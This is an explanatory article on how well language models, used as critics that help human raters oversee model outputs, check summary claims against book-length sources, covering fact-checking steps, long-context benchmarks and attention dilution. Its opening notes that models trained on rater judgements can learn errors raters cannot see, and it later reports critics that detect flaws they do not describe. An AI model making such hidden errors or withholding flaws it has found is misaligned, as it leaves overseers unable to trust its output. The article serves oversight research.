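# How reliably language models check claims against book-length and multi-document sources

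## Why a critic must be able to read the whole source

A rater, meaning a person who judges a language model's output, may have to judge a summary or report without having read its source, which can be a book, a long document or a set of documents. A source-checking critic is a language model that reads the source and lists the claims that the source contradicts or does not support. Developers want such critics because raters' judgements are used to train the model, which can therefore learn to make errors that raters cannot see.

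Take an invented case. A rater has a two-page summary of a novel about Ines, a land surveyor who inherits a mill. The novel runs to 130,000 tokens. Tokens are the units of text that models read, and by OpenAI's rule of thumb one token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the book has a little under 100,000 words. That is an ordinary length: the 67 books on which Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, tested language models average 127,324 tokens. The rater has half an hour, and a critic's list of alleged errors:

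- The summary puts the fire at the mill in May. The novel puts it in March.
- The summary has Ines tell a lawyer that her brother is dead. She only lets him think so.
- The summary mentions that Ines once visits Rome. The novel does not support this.

A model's context window is the most tokens it accepts in one input. If the window is larger than the novel, the whole text fits, but the model may not use all of it. The rater therefore can't rely on window size alone when deciding whether to believe the list.

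### From short passages to unread books

The difficulty goes back at least to OpenAI's attempt to train a model to summarise whole novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, found that a person needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarise it. Their model, a version of GPT-3, accepted only 2,048 tokens, so they cut each book into about 200 pieces of some 600 tokens. The model summarised each piece, then summarised those summaries in groups of about ten, and repeated the process until there was a single summary of the book. Raters judged each summary only against the text that the model had received, which above the lowest level was the model's own earlier summaries. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents those earlier summaries as assistance, since they save the rater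 from reading the source.

The method made rating practical, but it also hid errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model saw only a fragment and wrote that he was asking for "her hand in marriage", and a rater with the same fragment would have had little reason to object. Mistakes also compounded as the model summarized its own summaries. People who had read the books scored the final summaries well below what raters gave any of the smaller tasks. Wu and colleagues also worried about missing things that develop gradually across a book, such as a resentment that builds through details each too minor for a chapter summary. They liked the idea of having a model help raters check summaries against the book itself, but put it off, partly because their models could not take in enough text.

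A year later, some of the same researchers trained models to write critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worked with summaries, usually two to ten sentences long, of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique, the kingdom was in a video game. Most passages had fewer than 2,048 tokens. To test whether critiques helped human raters, the team used longer passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Raters found about 50% more flaws with the model's help, but they could also read the passage, and the whole task took them at most about ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues remarked that the task was not very hard for humans, and they named book-length question answering as one of the harder tasks to try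 next.

The novel about Ines is more than thirty times as long as the longest of those passages, which makes critiques harder for a rater to check. Saunders and colleagues noted that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one. A rater can settle the doubt by reading a 2,000-word article, but one who hasn't read the novel must either trust the critic or search for the relevant page.

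### Four steps that can fail separately

To check a claim, a critic has to find the evidence, combine it, judge the claim against it, and explain the verdict so that a rater can check it. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) similarly divides the task into retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and producing a justification. With a long source, it makes sense to treat combining the evidence as a separate step too, because the evidence for one claim may be spread across hundreds of pages.

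Finding evidence is hard even for people. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators check 185,445 short claims against the opening sections of Wikipedia pages, at two or three minutes a claim. Expert annotators then searched for evidence on a sample of the claims without a suggested time limit. The experts had also chosen 95.42% of the sentences the regular annotators picked, but the regular annotators had found only 72.36% of the evidence the experts found. Much of the evidence they missed was unnecessary. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert had added 34 sentences, mostly film credits, when one would have been enough.

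A critic can have all the relevant passages and still misjudge a claim because it doesn't combine them. Suppose an early chapter of a novel mentions that Ines's cousin married a man named Alves, and Alves buys the mill near the end. A summary that says the mill stays in the family is correct, though no single page says so. Even in FEVER, where claims average about nine tokens, about one in six claims required combining evidence from several sentences.

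A critic may find and combine the evidence correctly and still misjudge it. In one example from Karpinska and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a true claim about a benevolent ghost because the novel never explicitly calls her entirely benevolent. The model had identified the ghost's helpful acts but applied too strict a standard to them.

An explanation can fail even when the other steps have gone well. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines how well models support clinical answers with verbatim quotes. On its stricter count, which credits only the quotes that a model attached, Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1%. The score rose to 85.1% when another model could search the sections Claude Opus 5 had read and supply the missing evidence. A person with only the attached quotes would have seen far less support than the model had available. Saunders and colleagues measured a related gap in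 2022. They chose between two summaries using either the model's own estimate of whether each contained flaws or the severity of the flaw that the model's critiques exposed. Selecting by the estimates produced better summaries than selecting by the critiques, and larger models did not close the gap. The models apparently detected flaws that they did not describe.

A right verdict can also rest on the wrong evidence. The best system that Thorne and colleagues built in 2018 labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to produce the right evidence sentences for the verdicts that need them. GPT-4o, the most accurate model that Karpinska and colleagues tested in 2024, gave wrong explanations for about a fifth of its correct labels. Guo and colleagues distinguish good evidence, which helps to produce a correct verdict, from a good justification, which reflects how the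 model reached its verdict, correct or not.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of expert-annotated errors, that studies on helping people oversee models have mostly tested whether a judge reaches the right yes-or-no decision, and much less often whether the judge has found the real flaw. A correct "false" with an invented reason is close to useless to a rater holding a list of alleged errors, because it sends the rater to fix the wrong thing.

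### How much of the source a claim needs

Claims differ in evidence scope, that is, in how much of the source a reader needs in order to settle them. Karpinska and colleagues distinguish three scopes, which the novel about Ines can illustrate:

- One or two sentences. "The mill burns down in March" needs only the line that dates the fire.
- One passage. "Ines lets the lawyer believe that her brother is dead" needs the scene in his office, several pages of dialogue in which she never quite lies.
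- The whole work, which makes it a global claim. "By the end Ines has stopped trusting her brother" needs scenes from across the book, including any late scene in which she forgives him.

When readers sorted 121 pairs of claims about eight books in this way, they put 12.4% in the sentence group, 39.7% in the passage group and 47.9% in the global group. The sample is small, and the people who wrote the claims were trying to test models. Still, a two-page summary has to compress the book, which produces global claims, such as what a character wants, why a friendship ends or who was responsible for a fire.

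A claim that seems checkable against one passage may depend on the rest of the book. If a narrator says a fire happened in March but admits in the last chapter to having lied about the date, the earlier statement is not enough to confirm the month.

### One passage to confirm, the whole book to refute

The claim that Ines visits Rome is harder to place, because how much a critic must read depends on whether the claim is true. If she does go, one sentence anywhere in the book can confirm it, but if she doesn't, the critic must read the whole book before rejecting it. The reverse is true of "Ines never visits Rome", which one sentence can refute but only the whole novel can confirm.

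The exception is when the source contains a line the critic can quote against the claim. For example, someone in the novel may remark on the last page that Ines never saw Rome. If a claim gets wrong a detail that can take only one value, such as the month of the fire, the critic can quote a line that states the correct value. But the line has to be incompatible with the claim. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, since a person may hold two citizenships.

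*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for evidence that contains no sign of the thing in question. Such evidence justifies the answer "no" only if it is complete for the scope it covers and that scope includes everything the question asks about. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown". The paper's example asks whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. A complete index of the conference without the phrase justifies a "no", but the top twenty search results or a complete index of the main track alone would not. For Ines and Rome, the question covers the entire novel, so a critic that has read only nine-tenths of it and found no sign should answer "unknown".

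Small models often break this rule. Min and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs of short texts with the same question and facts, changing only the coverage. With a plain prompt, the models answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the evidence did not settle the question. When the texts only implied their coverage through the kind of source they named, the models were right at least 82% of the time on complete evidence and at most 28% of the time on partial evidence, under each of the four main prompts. Stating the rule helped overall, but further instructions often reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. The texts were short and the models were well below the strongest of 2026, so the study tests how these models judge evidence rather than how well they read long sources. Still, any critic that works from excerpts may make the same mistake,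 because excerpts are partial evidence by design.

A model may also judge a claim refuted when the evidence does not mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a way to write out a model's factual knowledge as an encyclopedia and check it. Its fact-checking prompt includes a hard rule against this error and three worked examples. Without the rule, a model acting as judge makes this mistake and labels more claims false.

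"The source does not support this" is the hardest verdict for a critic to reach and the hardest for a rater to check. When a critic finds a contradiction, it can cite a line for the rater to look up. In FEVER, every claim labeled "supported" or "refuted" has evidence sentences attached, while claims labeled "not enough info" have none. Suppose a critic says that a novel does not support the claim that a character visited Rome. The rater should search an electronic copy for "Rome", but the text may mention only the Spanish Steps, or a week at an aunt's house whose address appeared two hundred pages earlier. The critic can help a little by listing the closest passages it found, but the rater still has to trust that there were no closer ones.

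### When reading is the bottleneck

How accurately a critic reads the source limits how accurate its critiques can be, however well it writes. A critic may guess correctly or remember a famous book from its training, but a rater cannot count on either.

Most claims in a decent summary are true, so a critic that wrongly rejects even a small share of them can fill much of its error list with false alarms. Suppose the summary of the novel makes forty claims, two of them false, and the critic catches both. For one true claim in twenty, however, it overlooks the supporting passage and reports an error. That adds about two false alarms to the two real errors, so half of the list is wrong even though the critic judged about 95% of the claims correctly. A critic more reluctant to object would raise fewer false alarms but miss more false claims.

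The most direct way to test whether reading long texts is the limiting step is to keep the claims fixed and change the amount of text around the evidence. A critic that does well with the relevant chapter but badly with the whole novel has a problem with length. If it does badly with both, the problem is in combining or judging the evidence, and a larger context window will not fix it. Equal success with both would be evidence against length being the bottleneck. Karpinska and colleagues ran a version of this test on collections of short stories, giving models either the one story that a claim concerned or the entire collection.

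Another test is to give a system the correct answer for one of its steps. Thorne and colleagues did this with human annotations and found that their system was weakest at selecting evidence sentences. To test a critic this way, one would give it the passages a careful reader would cite and count how many of its errors disappear. If most remained, reading the whole source would not be the main problem.

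Both tests work best for claims that rest on a sentence or a passage. No single passage shows that Ines never went to Rome, and cutting the novel down to one chapter removes the evidence for a claim about the whole book along with the irrelevant text. Testing such claims requires whole books and people who have read them to supply the correct answers.

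## Tests that plant facts in long text

Most testers write the answers themselves because it is hard to recruit enough people who have read a whole book. In a planted-fact test, the tester inserts a known sentence or item into a long text and asks a model to find or use it. Nobody has to read the text, a program can generate thousands of questions, and the tester controls the length of the text and the position of the fact. However, the planted fact has no connection with the text around it, whereas the evidence for a claim about a novel is part of the story.

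Since 2023, researchers have made these tests harder in stages, largely because models began to pass the easier ones. The early tests cover little more than finding the evidence, which is the first of a critic's four steps. Later tests also require a model to combine several pieces of evidence.

### The answer in the middle

The best-known early result concerns the position of the evidence. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) took 2,655 questions that people had asked Google, each with an answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. They gave a model one question at a time along with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. A search program picked the others for their relevance to the question. If the question was who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the answer might be in a passage from a list of laureates, and another passage might be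 about Maria Goeppert Mayer, who won much later.

The researchers then moved the answer passage through the input and left the rest alone. A response counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer. With 20 passages, two of the models scored as follows:

| Position of the answer passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
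| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |
| Answer passage alone | 88.3% | 76.1% |
| No passages at all | 56.1% | 48.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored higher when the answer was near the beginning or end of the input than when it was in the middle. Its score fell 22 points when the answer moved from first place to tenth, leaving it slightly below its score with no passages, when it could rely only on its memory of the training data. Claude-1.3's scores varied by about four points, so the size of the drop depended heavily on the model. These inputs averaged only about 2,900 tokens, less than a fortieth of the length of the novel about Ines. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a context window four times as large had almost identical scores on the same inputs.

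If a critic had such a dip, it would miss more errors about the middle chapters than about the opening or the end. The rater could not tell this from the critic's list of errors.

Liu and colleagues also used a simpler task to test whether models could look things up. They gave a model a list of paired random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect. With 300 pairs, or about 15,000 tokens, the larger-window GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was at the worst position in the list. It scored 100% when the requested identifier appeared before the list as well as after it. A model of this kind processes text in order, so when the question comes only at the end, it processes the whole list before reaching the question. Putting the claims before the novel as well as after it is therefore an easy precaution for a model that checks claims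 against a novel, though the same repetition hardly changed the results with Wikipedia passages.

Later work suggests that the U-shaped pattern is not universal. *HELMET* (2024) extended the experiment to inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, with the fact at six evenly spaced positions. Models generally did best with facts near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes weak performance in the middle to training that doesn't emphasize that any position can hold important information. Training a small model on questions about segments of roughly 128 tokens within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens largely removed this weakness. Position effects therefore seem to depend on how developers train a model, so it is worth measuring them for each new critic instead of assuming that the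 middle chapters are always the weak spot.

### A needle in a haystack

The needle-in-a-haystack test, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023, is simpler in that it has no competing passages. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that the needle answers. The model passes if it returns what the needle contains. Kamradt hid a sentence about San Francisco in a collection of Paul Graham's essays. The tester repeats the question with haystacks of different lengths and with the needle at different depths.

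By 2024 this test no longer separated good models from bad ones. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined 17 models with windows of 32K tokens or more and found nearly perfect scores on it. One reason is that a model can do well by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) calculated that about 90% of the words in the standard question also occur in the needle.

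A critic that passes a planted-fact test can probably confirm a claim such as "the mill burns down in March" if the novel states it in similar words. Failing is more informative than passing, because a critic that can't find a sentence when given nearly the same words is unlikely to handle harder claims.

### Claimed and effective length

Hsieh and colleagues built RULER to test more than this one skill. It has 13 tasks in four families, all of them generated by program:

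- Retrieval. The needle is a line such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the model must return the number. Harder versions add decoy needles with other names, or plant several numbers under one name and ask for all of them.
- Tracing. Statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 lie scattered through the text. The model must list every variable with the value 12345, here X1, X2 and X3.
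- Aggregation. The input is a long list of words, and the model must return the most frequent ones. No single line contains the answer.
- Question answering. The paragraph with the answer sits among other paragraphs from the same collection, much as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

The tracing task is a simplified version of the problem with Ines's cousin, who marries Alves early in the novel, long before Alves buys the mill. The aggregation tasks are meant to stand in for summarising, but they involve counting words, which is very different from working out why a friendship ended.

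RULER also gave the field a working definition of effective context length, the input length up to which a model still performs to a stated standard. Hsieh and colleagues ran 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths from 4K to 128K tokens and averaged the 13 scores at each length. Their standard was 85.6%, the average of Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, on inputs of 4K tokens. A model's effective length is the longest tested length at which it beats that figure. Some of the results from 2024:

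| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | over 128K | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 81.2% |
| GLM4 (9B) | 1M | 64K | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 128K | 64K | 66.6% |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 128K | 32K | 53.7% |
| Mistral v0.2 (7B) | 32K | 16K | 13.8% |
| LWM (7B) | 1M | under 4K | 65.0% |

Ten of the 17 models met the threshold at 32K tokens. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro met it at 128K, which is roughly the length of the novel about Ines. LWM, which has a claimed window of a million tokens, scored below the threshold even at 4K, though its score fell only slowly as the input grew.

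A small difference in score can greatly change a model's effective length. A version of Llama 3 with a claimed window of a million tokens scored 85.4% at 32K, so its effective length is 16K, but another quarter of a point would have doubled it. The standard also allows many errors. A critic with the highest error rate it allows would misjudge nearly six of the forty claims in a summary. The scoring also checks only for the expected items in the output and doesn't penalize wrong extras. For a critic, wrong extras are false alarms, which RULER therefore hardly measures.

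The most useful evidence from Hsieh and colleagues may be the kinds of failure they found. They closely examined Yi-34B, a model with a claimed window of 200K tokens, on inputs of up to 256K. When they filled the whole haystack with decoy needles, the model lost about 40 points at the greatest length, and it often returned a number that appeared near the right one in the text. Asking for eight items instead of one lowered its score by about 15 points. In one word-counting task at 128K, it copied more than 80% of its output from the worked example at the start of the prompt.

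On question answering, Yi-34B's accuracy on the longest inputs fell towards its score with no text, and its answers sometimes matched those it gave from memory. A critic that failed this way on a famous novel would still produce fluent, plausible verdicts, so the rater would have no sign that it had stopped using the book.

Hsieh and colleagues present RULER as a convenient check but prefer more realistic tests, including the claims about novels that Karpinska and colleagues collected.

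### When the question and the fact share no words

Summaries rarely repeat the wording of the book, so NoLiMa tests whether models can find a fact when the question is worded differently from the text. Modarressi and colleagues plant a sentence such as "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and ask which character has been to Dresden. The opera house is in Dresden, so the answer is Yuki, but the question and the planted sentence have almost no words in common. A harder version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, which also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony. The claim that Ines visits Rome poses the same problem if the novel mentions only the Spanish Steps.

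The haystacks consist of short snippets from ten books, shuffled together so that a model can't rely on having memorised the books. There are 58 pairs of questions and needles. The researchers placed each needle at 26 positions in each of five haystacks, which makes 7,540 tests at every length. To make sure that no other character in the snippets had been to Dresden, they had a language model search the text in chunks of about 250 tokens, then checked by hand whatever it flagged.

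A response is correct if it contains the right name. Each model's base score comes from its best results on texts of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens. Its effective length is the longest input on which it scores above 85% of that base. Unlike RULER's fixed threshold, this relative threshold distinguishes a model whose accuracy drops on long text from one that does poorly on the questions at any length.

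In the first version of *NoLiMa*, ten of the 12 models had fallen to less than half of their base score by 32K tokens. At that length, GPT-4o dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%, Llama 3.3 70B from 97.3% to 42.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 87.6% to 29.8%. GPT-4o had an effective length of 8K tokens, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had one of 2K, despite a claimed window of two million. In the later conference version, 11 of 13 models fell below half of their base score at 32K.

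A control experiment suggests that the model failed at finding the relevant fact rather than at reasoning about it. Llama 3.3 70B answered 98.5% of questions correctly at 32K tokens when the question named the opera house itself. The researchers then kept the original questions but offered four names from the text as choices, one of them correct. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 93.1% on one-step questions and from 25.9% to 87.2% on two-step questions. Lucky guesses would explain less than a third of those gains. The model could evidently connect the opera house with Dresden or Saxony once it had a word to search for. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the original failures to attention, which has more text to cover as the input grows.

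Matching words can also mislead models. Adding an irrelevant sentence that contained the question's key word cut GPT-4o's effective length from 8K tokens to 1K. A novel in which Ines's brother keeps talking about Rome would contain many such sentences, while the only scene that shows her there might never name the city.

Reasoning step by step helped, but accuracy in long texts stayed low. On the two-step questions at 32K tokens, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 25.9% to 34.3%. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, scored 99.9% on the ten hardest pairs in short texts but 31.1% at 32K.

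The position of the needle mattered less here than in the 2023 experiments. On one-step questions, scores were still lower when the needle was in the middle of a long input. On two-step questions, longer texts lowered scores wherever the needle was, even within the last 2,000 tokens, so putting the important chapters last would not have helped a critic avoid this problem.

All these models are several generations old, so their scores are of little use in judging a critic of late 2026. The comparison between the two kinds of question is still more useful. The same model on the same text can score almost perfectly or quite poorly depending on whether the question repeats the wording of the evidence, so a high score on an ordinary needle test is weak support for trusting a critic with paraphrased claims.

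### Telling copies apart and following links

Two newer tests plant many similar items. MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, hides several near-identical items in a long conversation, and the model must return one identified by its position among them. In a small example, a user requests a poem about rivers, an essay about rivers, another poem about rivers, a poem about mills and, much later, a third poem about rivers. The final instruction is to return the second poem about rivers. A search for "poem about rivers" finds three matches, so the model has to track their order to pick the right poem and reproduce it.

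Novels contain this kind of repetition too. If Ines visits the lawyer three times and a summary has her sign the papers on the second visit, a critic that confuses the visits may accept a false claim or reject a true one.

The hardest standard version has eight matching items, and OpenAI's models have nearly solved it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model in September 2026, gives the following scores on the second version of the test:

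| Input length | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256K to 512K tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512K to 1M tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Even the shorter range starts at about twice the length of the novel about Ines. OpenAI ran these tests itself and reports the best score across all effort settings, so a critic on a lower setting may do worse. Still, picking the right one of eight similar items in a single book no longer seems to be a serious problem for the best models.

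GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow connections in a long list of one-way links between named points. Suppose the list has only five links: A→B, B→C, D→B, A→E and E→F. One kind of question requires a breadth-first search, which here means finding the points a given number of steps from a starting point. One step from A leads to B and E, so the answer for two steps is C and F. The other kind asks for the parents of a point, meaning every point with a link to it. The parents of B are A and D.

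The score, F1, combines precision (the share of listed points that are right) and recall (the share of right points that are listed). It equals twice their product divided by their sum. If a model overlooks the link A→E, it answers only C. Its precision is then 1 and its recall 0.5, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 67%. If it lists C, F and one wrong point, F1 is 80%. A model's score therefore falls when it omits a right point or adds a wrong one, as a critic's should for misses and false alarms.

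The two kinds of question resemble different jobs of a critic. The search is like tracing how the mill stays in Ines's family, where missing one marriage breaks the chain. Finding all the parents of a point is more like checking that Ines never visits Rome, because the model has to check every line in the list for another parent. The comparison is limited because every link in GraphWalks is explicit and every name is always spelled the same way, so word matching helps at every step.

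Agentpedia, a website that covers new models, gives scores for two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, and the older Claude Opus 4.8. On searches, Mythos 5 reached an F1 of 91.1% at 256K tokens and 79.4% at 1M, while Opus 4.8 reached 85.9% and 68.1%. On parents at 1M tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 83.3%. The site jc-aiwiki lists the same search scores at 1M and describes the Mythos 5 results as averages over five trials at maximum effort. At 1M tokens, Mythos 5 thus made few errors in finding direct links and had more trouble following chains of several steps.

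Anthropic has since moved to a different kind of test. The long-context sections of its *System Cards* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) list only ProgramBench, in which a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write new code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks. Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding because the work can fill the whole million-token window and resembles what customers do.

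However, it is poor evidence about a critic that checks claims against sources. A critic that overlooks a scene in a novel gets no signal that it made a mistake, whereas a model that writes a program can run it and see that something is wrong.

### Whether finding predicts using

High scores on planted facts would matter more if they predicted how well models handle long text in practice. The broadest check so far is *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), which tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8K to 1M tokens. Its "foundational" tasks are eight-item MRCR, GraphWalks and OOLONG. In OOLONG, the model has to find many related facts across the input and combine them, for example into a count. Huang and colleagues chose it to replace RULER's aggregation tasks, on which the strongest models already scored near the maximum.

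The second group, the application tasks, is closer to ordinary use. In one, a model must search a large collection for passages relevant to a question. In others, it must learn to classify texts from examples in the prompt, understand large collections of code, or recall details from long conversations. A third group contains realistic questions about documents that the researchers left at their original length.

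Huang and colleagues summarise a model's results on a task as the average height of its curve of score against input length. For each pair of neighbouring lengths, they multiply the mean of the two scores by the distance between the lengths, then add up these products and divide by the whole range. They calculate this figure once for lengths up to 128K tokens and once for lengths up to 1M. In the second figure, the stretch from 512K to 1M covers about half of the range, so it carries about half of the weight. They then combine the three groups in a way that penalises a weak result in any of them.

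Relative decay is the drop from the first combined score to the second, as a share of the first. It averaged 24.3% across the 26 models, ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 in its non-reasoning mode. This average can understate how much scores fall at the longest inputs. A model that scores 90 on a task at every length up to 512K and 50 at 1M averages about 80 over the full range, a decay of 11%, although its score at 1M is 44% lower. The realistic questions at fixed length reduce the figure further because they contribute the same score to both totals. The average can also overstate how badly models read long text. When an input was too long for a model's window, the researchers cut out the middle, so some of the decay comes from text the model never received.

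The decline in scores on longer text also varied greatly between tasks. GPT-5.2 fell from 88.2 to 47.3 on MRCR and from 74.9 to 30.5 on picking relevant passages, but scored 98.0 on learning from examples over the full range. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the best combined score up to 128K, fell from 85.0 to 49.7 on MRCR. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest how much the best models improved within months, though the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

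In ATLAS, how well a model finds facts partly predicts how well it uses them. Across models, the foundational and application scores share 61% of their variance at lengths up to 128K tokens (a correlation of about 0.78), and 73% when lengths up to 1M are included. Stronger models tend to do better at most things, so some of this overlap would appear even if finding facts contributed nothing to using them.

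Despite the overlap, 15 of the 26 models ranked at least four places apart on the two groups of tasks at lengths up to 128K. GPT-5.2 came third on the foundational tasks and twelfth on the applications, while Kimi-K2.6 came eighteenth and sixth. Someone who chose a critic by its planted-fact scores would have preferred GPT-5.2, even though Kimi-K2.6 did better on the applications.

Planted-fact tests differed in how well they predicted results on other tasks. Huang and colleagues compared how each task ranked the models up to 128K tokens, using a measure on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement with the ranking on picking relevant passages was 0.70 for MRCR, 0.71 for GraphWalks and 0.87 for OOLONG. These figures are rough because they cover only 26 models, but they fit the idea that gathering many scattered facts is closer to real reading than locating one item,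 however well hidden. None of the three predicted results on code well, with figures of 0.07, 0.17 and 0.39 respectively.

Two limits matter especially for source-checking critics. Huang and colleagues left out open-ended summaries because they knew of no reliable way to score long ones automatically, and none of the tasks they ran at several lengths involves judging whether claims about a story are true or false. ATLAS also predates GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1. If the newest models now find almost everything a tester plants, the link between finding facts and using them may have weakened, because a test can't distinguish strong models when they all score close to 100%.

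## The same task in longer text

Longer versions of a task are often harder in other ways, so a model's lower score on them may not be due to length. In GraphWalks, for instance, a longer input means more links to follow. Researchers can isolate the effect of length by keeping the task fixed and adding text around it. There is some reason to expect scores to fall even then, because of how models combine information across a text.

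### How attention thins out

Most language models are transformers, networks that process a text in layers. In each layer, every token collects information from the tokens before it through an operation called attention. The model gives each earlier token a score for its relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of what the tokens contribute. The formula that turns scores into weights is called softmax. For n tokens with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is:

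weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here exp(s) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power s. It is always positive, so even an irrelevant token gets a little of the weight.

Suppose a critic is checking whether the mill in the novel about Ines burns down in March. In an idealised case, one token settles the matter and scores 10, while all the others score 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,026 and exp(0) is 1, the relevant token's weight among 1,000 tokens is 22,026 / (22,026 + 999), or about 96%. In a longer text the same score gets a much smaller share:

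| Tokens in the text | Weight of the relevant token | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 9.2 |
| 130,000 (the novel) | 14% | 11.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 13.8 |

The last column follows from the formula because the relevant token gets half the weight when its exp(s) equals the sum of all the others, which is n − 1, so its score must exceed theirs by ln(n − 1). *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a lead of ln((n − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) over every other token guarantees a weight of at least 1 − ε. Raising the weight from half to 90% adds about 2.2 to each figure in the column.

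The required lead grows slowly, doubling while the text becomes a thousand times longer, but nothing in the formula makes the actual lead grow. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every token's weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

In real text, unlike in the idealised case, irrelevant tokens don't all score 0. If a hundred tokens score 9, the relevant token with its 10 gets less than 3% of the weight, even with no other text. A novel that repeatedly mentions Rome could easily contain a hundred such tokens. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that a longer text is also more likely to contain a token that scores fairly high by coincidence.

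Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured this dilution in a small model (0.6 billion parameters) that they trained to pick out the one document in its input that answers a query. On one set of queries, its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents (about 45,000 tokens) to 0.2% with 10,000 documents (about a million tokens). In one of the model's layers, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew.

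They then tried fixes for dilution. One multiplies all the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, much as *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) had proposed for the number of tokens. In the idealised case, a multiplier of 1 at 1,000 tokens grows to 2 at a million. This doubles the lead from 10 to 20 and brings the weight back above 99%. Another lets some layers draw on only a few selected documents. With such changes, the task score at a million tokens rose from 0.2% to 20.0%.

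That recovery is good evidence that dilution caused much of the drop in accuracy, but most of the drop remains unexplained. A conventional search system built on the same base model, which compares the query with each document separately, also dropped from 95.5% to 20.2%. The larger collection contained many more documents chosen for their resemblance to the right ones, which made the task itself harder in a way that no change to attention would fix.

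### Early tokens, recent tokens and unfamiliar distances

Dilution alone would affect every part of a book equally. The U-shaped curve, with its dip for evidence in the middle, needs another explanation.

Position bias, the tendency to favor text because of where it appears, comes partly from the causal mask, a rule that lets each token draw on itself and earlier tokens but not later ones. In a three-token text where each token spreads its attention evenly over everything it can reach, the third token is an equal mix of all three after one layer. In the second layer, it averages the first token, which is still purely itself, the second, which is now half first and half second, and its own equal mix. The first token's share of the result is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 61%, against 28% for the second and 11% for the third. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues,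 2025) proves that under certain assumptions the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text is about.

Position encodings, which give a model information about the order of tokens, have the opposite effect. Common kinds lower the scores of distant tokens, which favours recent text. Experiments by Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that combining an advantage for early tokens with one for recent tokens is not enough to produce a U-shaped pattern. They trained small networks to look up a label in a list of eight labelled items. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, the networks favoured early items, and more layers strengthened the preference. The U appeared only when the training answers lay at the two ends of the list. Eight items are far fewer than a novel contains, but the result fits the earlier finding that suitable training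 can largely remove the weakness in the middle.

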